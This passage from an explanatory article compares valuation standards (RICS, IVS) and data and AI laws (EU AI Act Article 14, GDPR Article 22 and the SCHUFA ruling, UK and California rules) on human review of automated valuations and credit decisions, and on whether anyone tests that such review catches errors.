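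Under the standard, firms that automate outputs or produce them in large numbers must check random samples at regular intervals. They don't have to write a reasoned judgment on each output, which would be impossible for 10,000 automated valuations, but they remain accountable for every one. These checks are similar to the random checks of automatically accepted values described in the previous section.

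The standard lets the firm decide how many valuations to check, what counts as an error and what to do when it finds one. A firm could comply by checking ten valuations, but even if it found no errors, as many as a quarter of all its valuations could still be wrong (at 95 percent confidence). To show that no more than 1 percent are wrong, it would need to check about 300 and find no errors.

### When is a model's output a valuation?

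The International Valuation Standards (IVS) apply where a law or professional body adopts them, or where client and valuer agree to use them. In the current edition, the chapter on models, IVS 105, states that no model can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgment. The International Valuation Standards Council, which writes the standards, reached the same conclusion in a paper on residential automated valuation models, and the Australian Property Institute endorsed that conclusion. One of the paper's reasons is that no valuer takes part in creating either the model or its output.

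RICS has a matching rule in its valuation manual, the Red Book. *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), a post on the RICS members' site, quotes the rule that output from an automated valuation model is not compliant if no valuer has applied professional judgment to it. A firm can therefore sell 10,000 automated estimates and check them by sampling, but it can't call them Red Book valuations.

These rules control what a valuer may call the figure. They don't stop a lender from using an automated estimate that isn't called a valuation, and US lenders do this routinely.

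IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026), a draft of the next edition of the standards, would require the valuer and client to agree in advance on any significant use of AI or other tools with opaque logic. They would also have to agree on whether the result will be a single figure, a range or a figure within a range. A range is optional, and the passage on ranges sets no probability that a range must meet.

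The draft also distinguishes a model's output from a value, which is the valuer's own conclusion. In these terms, the $187,627 for the Ames house is an output until a valuer adopts it. How much work the valuer must do before adopting it is a matter of professional judgment. Unless the file records the checks, it would be hard to tell whether the valuer spent ten seconds or an hour on the figure.

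The draft allows for two kinds of later review. In one, a second valuer checks whether the first followed the standards, without giving an opinion on the value. In the other, the second valuer gives an opinion on the value but not on the process. A client who orders only the first kind could be told that a valuation followed the standards even though it badly overvalued the house.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

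The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what a reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
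- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That would rule out some of the worst arrangements, such as the one at Polish job centers where managers prohibited overrides.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that people be enabled to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had learned to judge AI output critically and still scored lower when it contained planted errors. Article 14 does prescribe a procedure for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border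 authorities.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

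Valuing the security for a loan is probably not a high-risk use in itself. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, but an AVM values a home, and its estimate doesn't depend on who wants to buy it. The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive also separates the two, with one article on assessing whether the borrower can repay and another on valuing the property. It forbids lenders from basing the assessment of the borrower mainly on the home being worth more than the loan.

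The Act would, however, cover a bank's software that combines the home's value with the applicant's income and debts and then recommends approval or refusal, because that software evaluates a person's creditworthiness. The people overseeing it should be able to catch errors, including a bad valuation. A property tax model is not on the list either, although a wrong value can cost an owner money every year.

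### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

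Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank rejected a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

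The EU Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The EU Court reasoned that treating only the bank's step as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it, wouldn't have to.

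The same reasoning might apply to some property valuations. Suppose a bank lends at most 80 percent of a home's value, and an applicant wants €240,000 to buy a €300,000 house. The AVM returns €280,000, which limits the loan to €224,000, and the bank's software refuses the application. The bank has then made an automated decision. If a clerk refuses the application instead but always follows the vendor's figure, the applicant could argue that the vendor, like SCHUFA, made the decision.

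This argument has two difficulties. First, it works only if the vendor processes personal data. In a 2007 opinion, EU data protection authorities explained that a home's value is information about an object but can become personal data when someone uses it to determine the owner's taxes. A value used to decide a particular person's loan seems at least as personal. Second, SCHUFA's score predicted the woman's own behavior, while an AVM predicts buyers' behavior. A court could reasonably limit the ruling to scores about people.

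Where Article 22 does apply, the applicant can also ask for an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Dutch property owners can separately rely on the Supreme Court's decisions on automated tax valuations.

### What counts as human involvement?

Article 22 gives companies a reason to involve a person in the process, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that token involvement doesn't count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

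The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Most automated decisions with significant effects no longer need to fall under one of the three exceptions, but those based on sensitive data, such as health records, still face stricter conditions. California's privacy agency has written its own definition, in regulations that give businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions until January 1, 2027 to comply.

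| | When a person is sufficiently involved | What people can do if nobody was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | The reviewer has authority and competence, and considers all relevant data | Get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, where the exception is a contract or consent |
| UK law | There is "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Get information about the decision, make representations, get human intervention and contest it |
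| California | The reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Get notice and an explanation, and opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person instead |

The UK Act doesn't define "meaningful". Organizations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful. Under the UK data regulator's more concrete AI guidance, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

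California's definition is the easiest to apply. The analyst in the earlier example knows how to read the estimate and has the authority to change it, but can hardly analyze it along with other relevant information in the 29 seconds available for each home. The analyst's approval would therefore probably not meet the definition. The rule would not help the homeowner, though, because California's privacy law applies to businesses, not government offices. The law also exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so it does not apply to most mortgage applications.

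In all three places, a person's rights under these rules apply only if the reviewer did too little. A borrower can't use them to demand a second look if the reviewer was competent but mistaken. The company is also the first to judge whether its own review was good enough, and it has an interest in deciding that it was.

Courts sometimes reject a company's claim that its staff meaningfully reviewed an automated decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. Few borrowers or homeowners could afford to take a lender to an appeal court.

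### Does any rule require proof that review works?

Before 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms and found none that required an organization to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch. The newer rules compared here come closer, but none of them requires this either.

The US agencies require tests of the model, which a lender could pass without any reviewers. RICS requires random checks of mass-produced outputs, which can reveal how often the outputs are wrong. But if the surveyors doing the checks miss most errors, the outputs will seem more accurate than they are. The UK regulator's warning about routine agreement concerns reviewers' behavior, but an agreement rate alone can't show whether the reviewers are careless or the model is good.

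The AI Act offers the best legal argument for testing whether human oversight works. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the developer's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed. A regulator could reasonably ask how the developer knows that those measures are effective. But the Act doesn't specify a test or a minimum result, and for credit systems the developer generally carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. A developer could therefore describe the override button, the training course and the warning about automation bias without finding out whether anyone catches a wrong output.

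The US agencies' objection to fixed numbers is partly valid here too. A catch rate adequate for ordinary suburban houses may be far too low for hospital scans, and a small lender can't run large experiments. But regulators could require organizations to measure and report the rate without setting a minimum. Small lenders could pool their tests or rely on a vendor's, as the agencies already allow them to do for the models.
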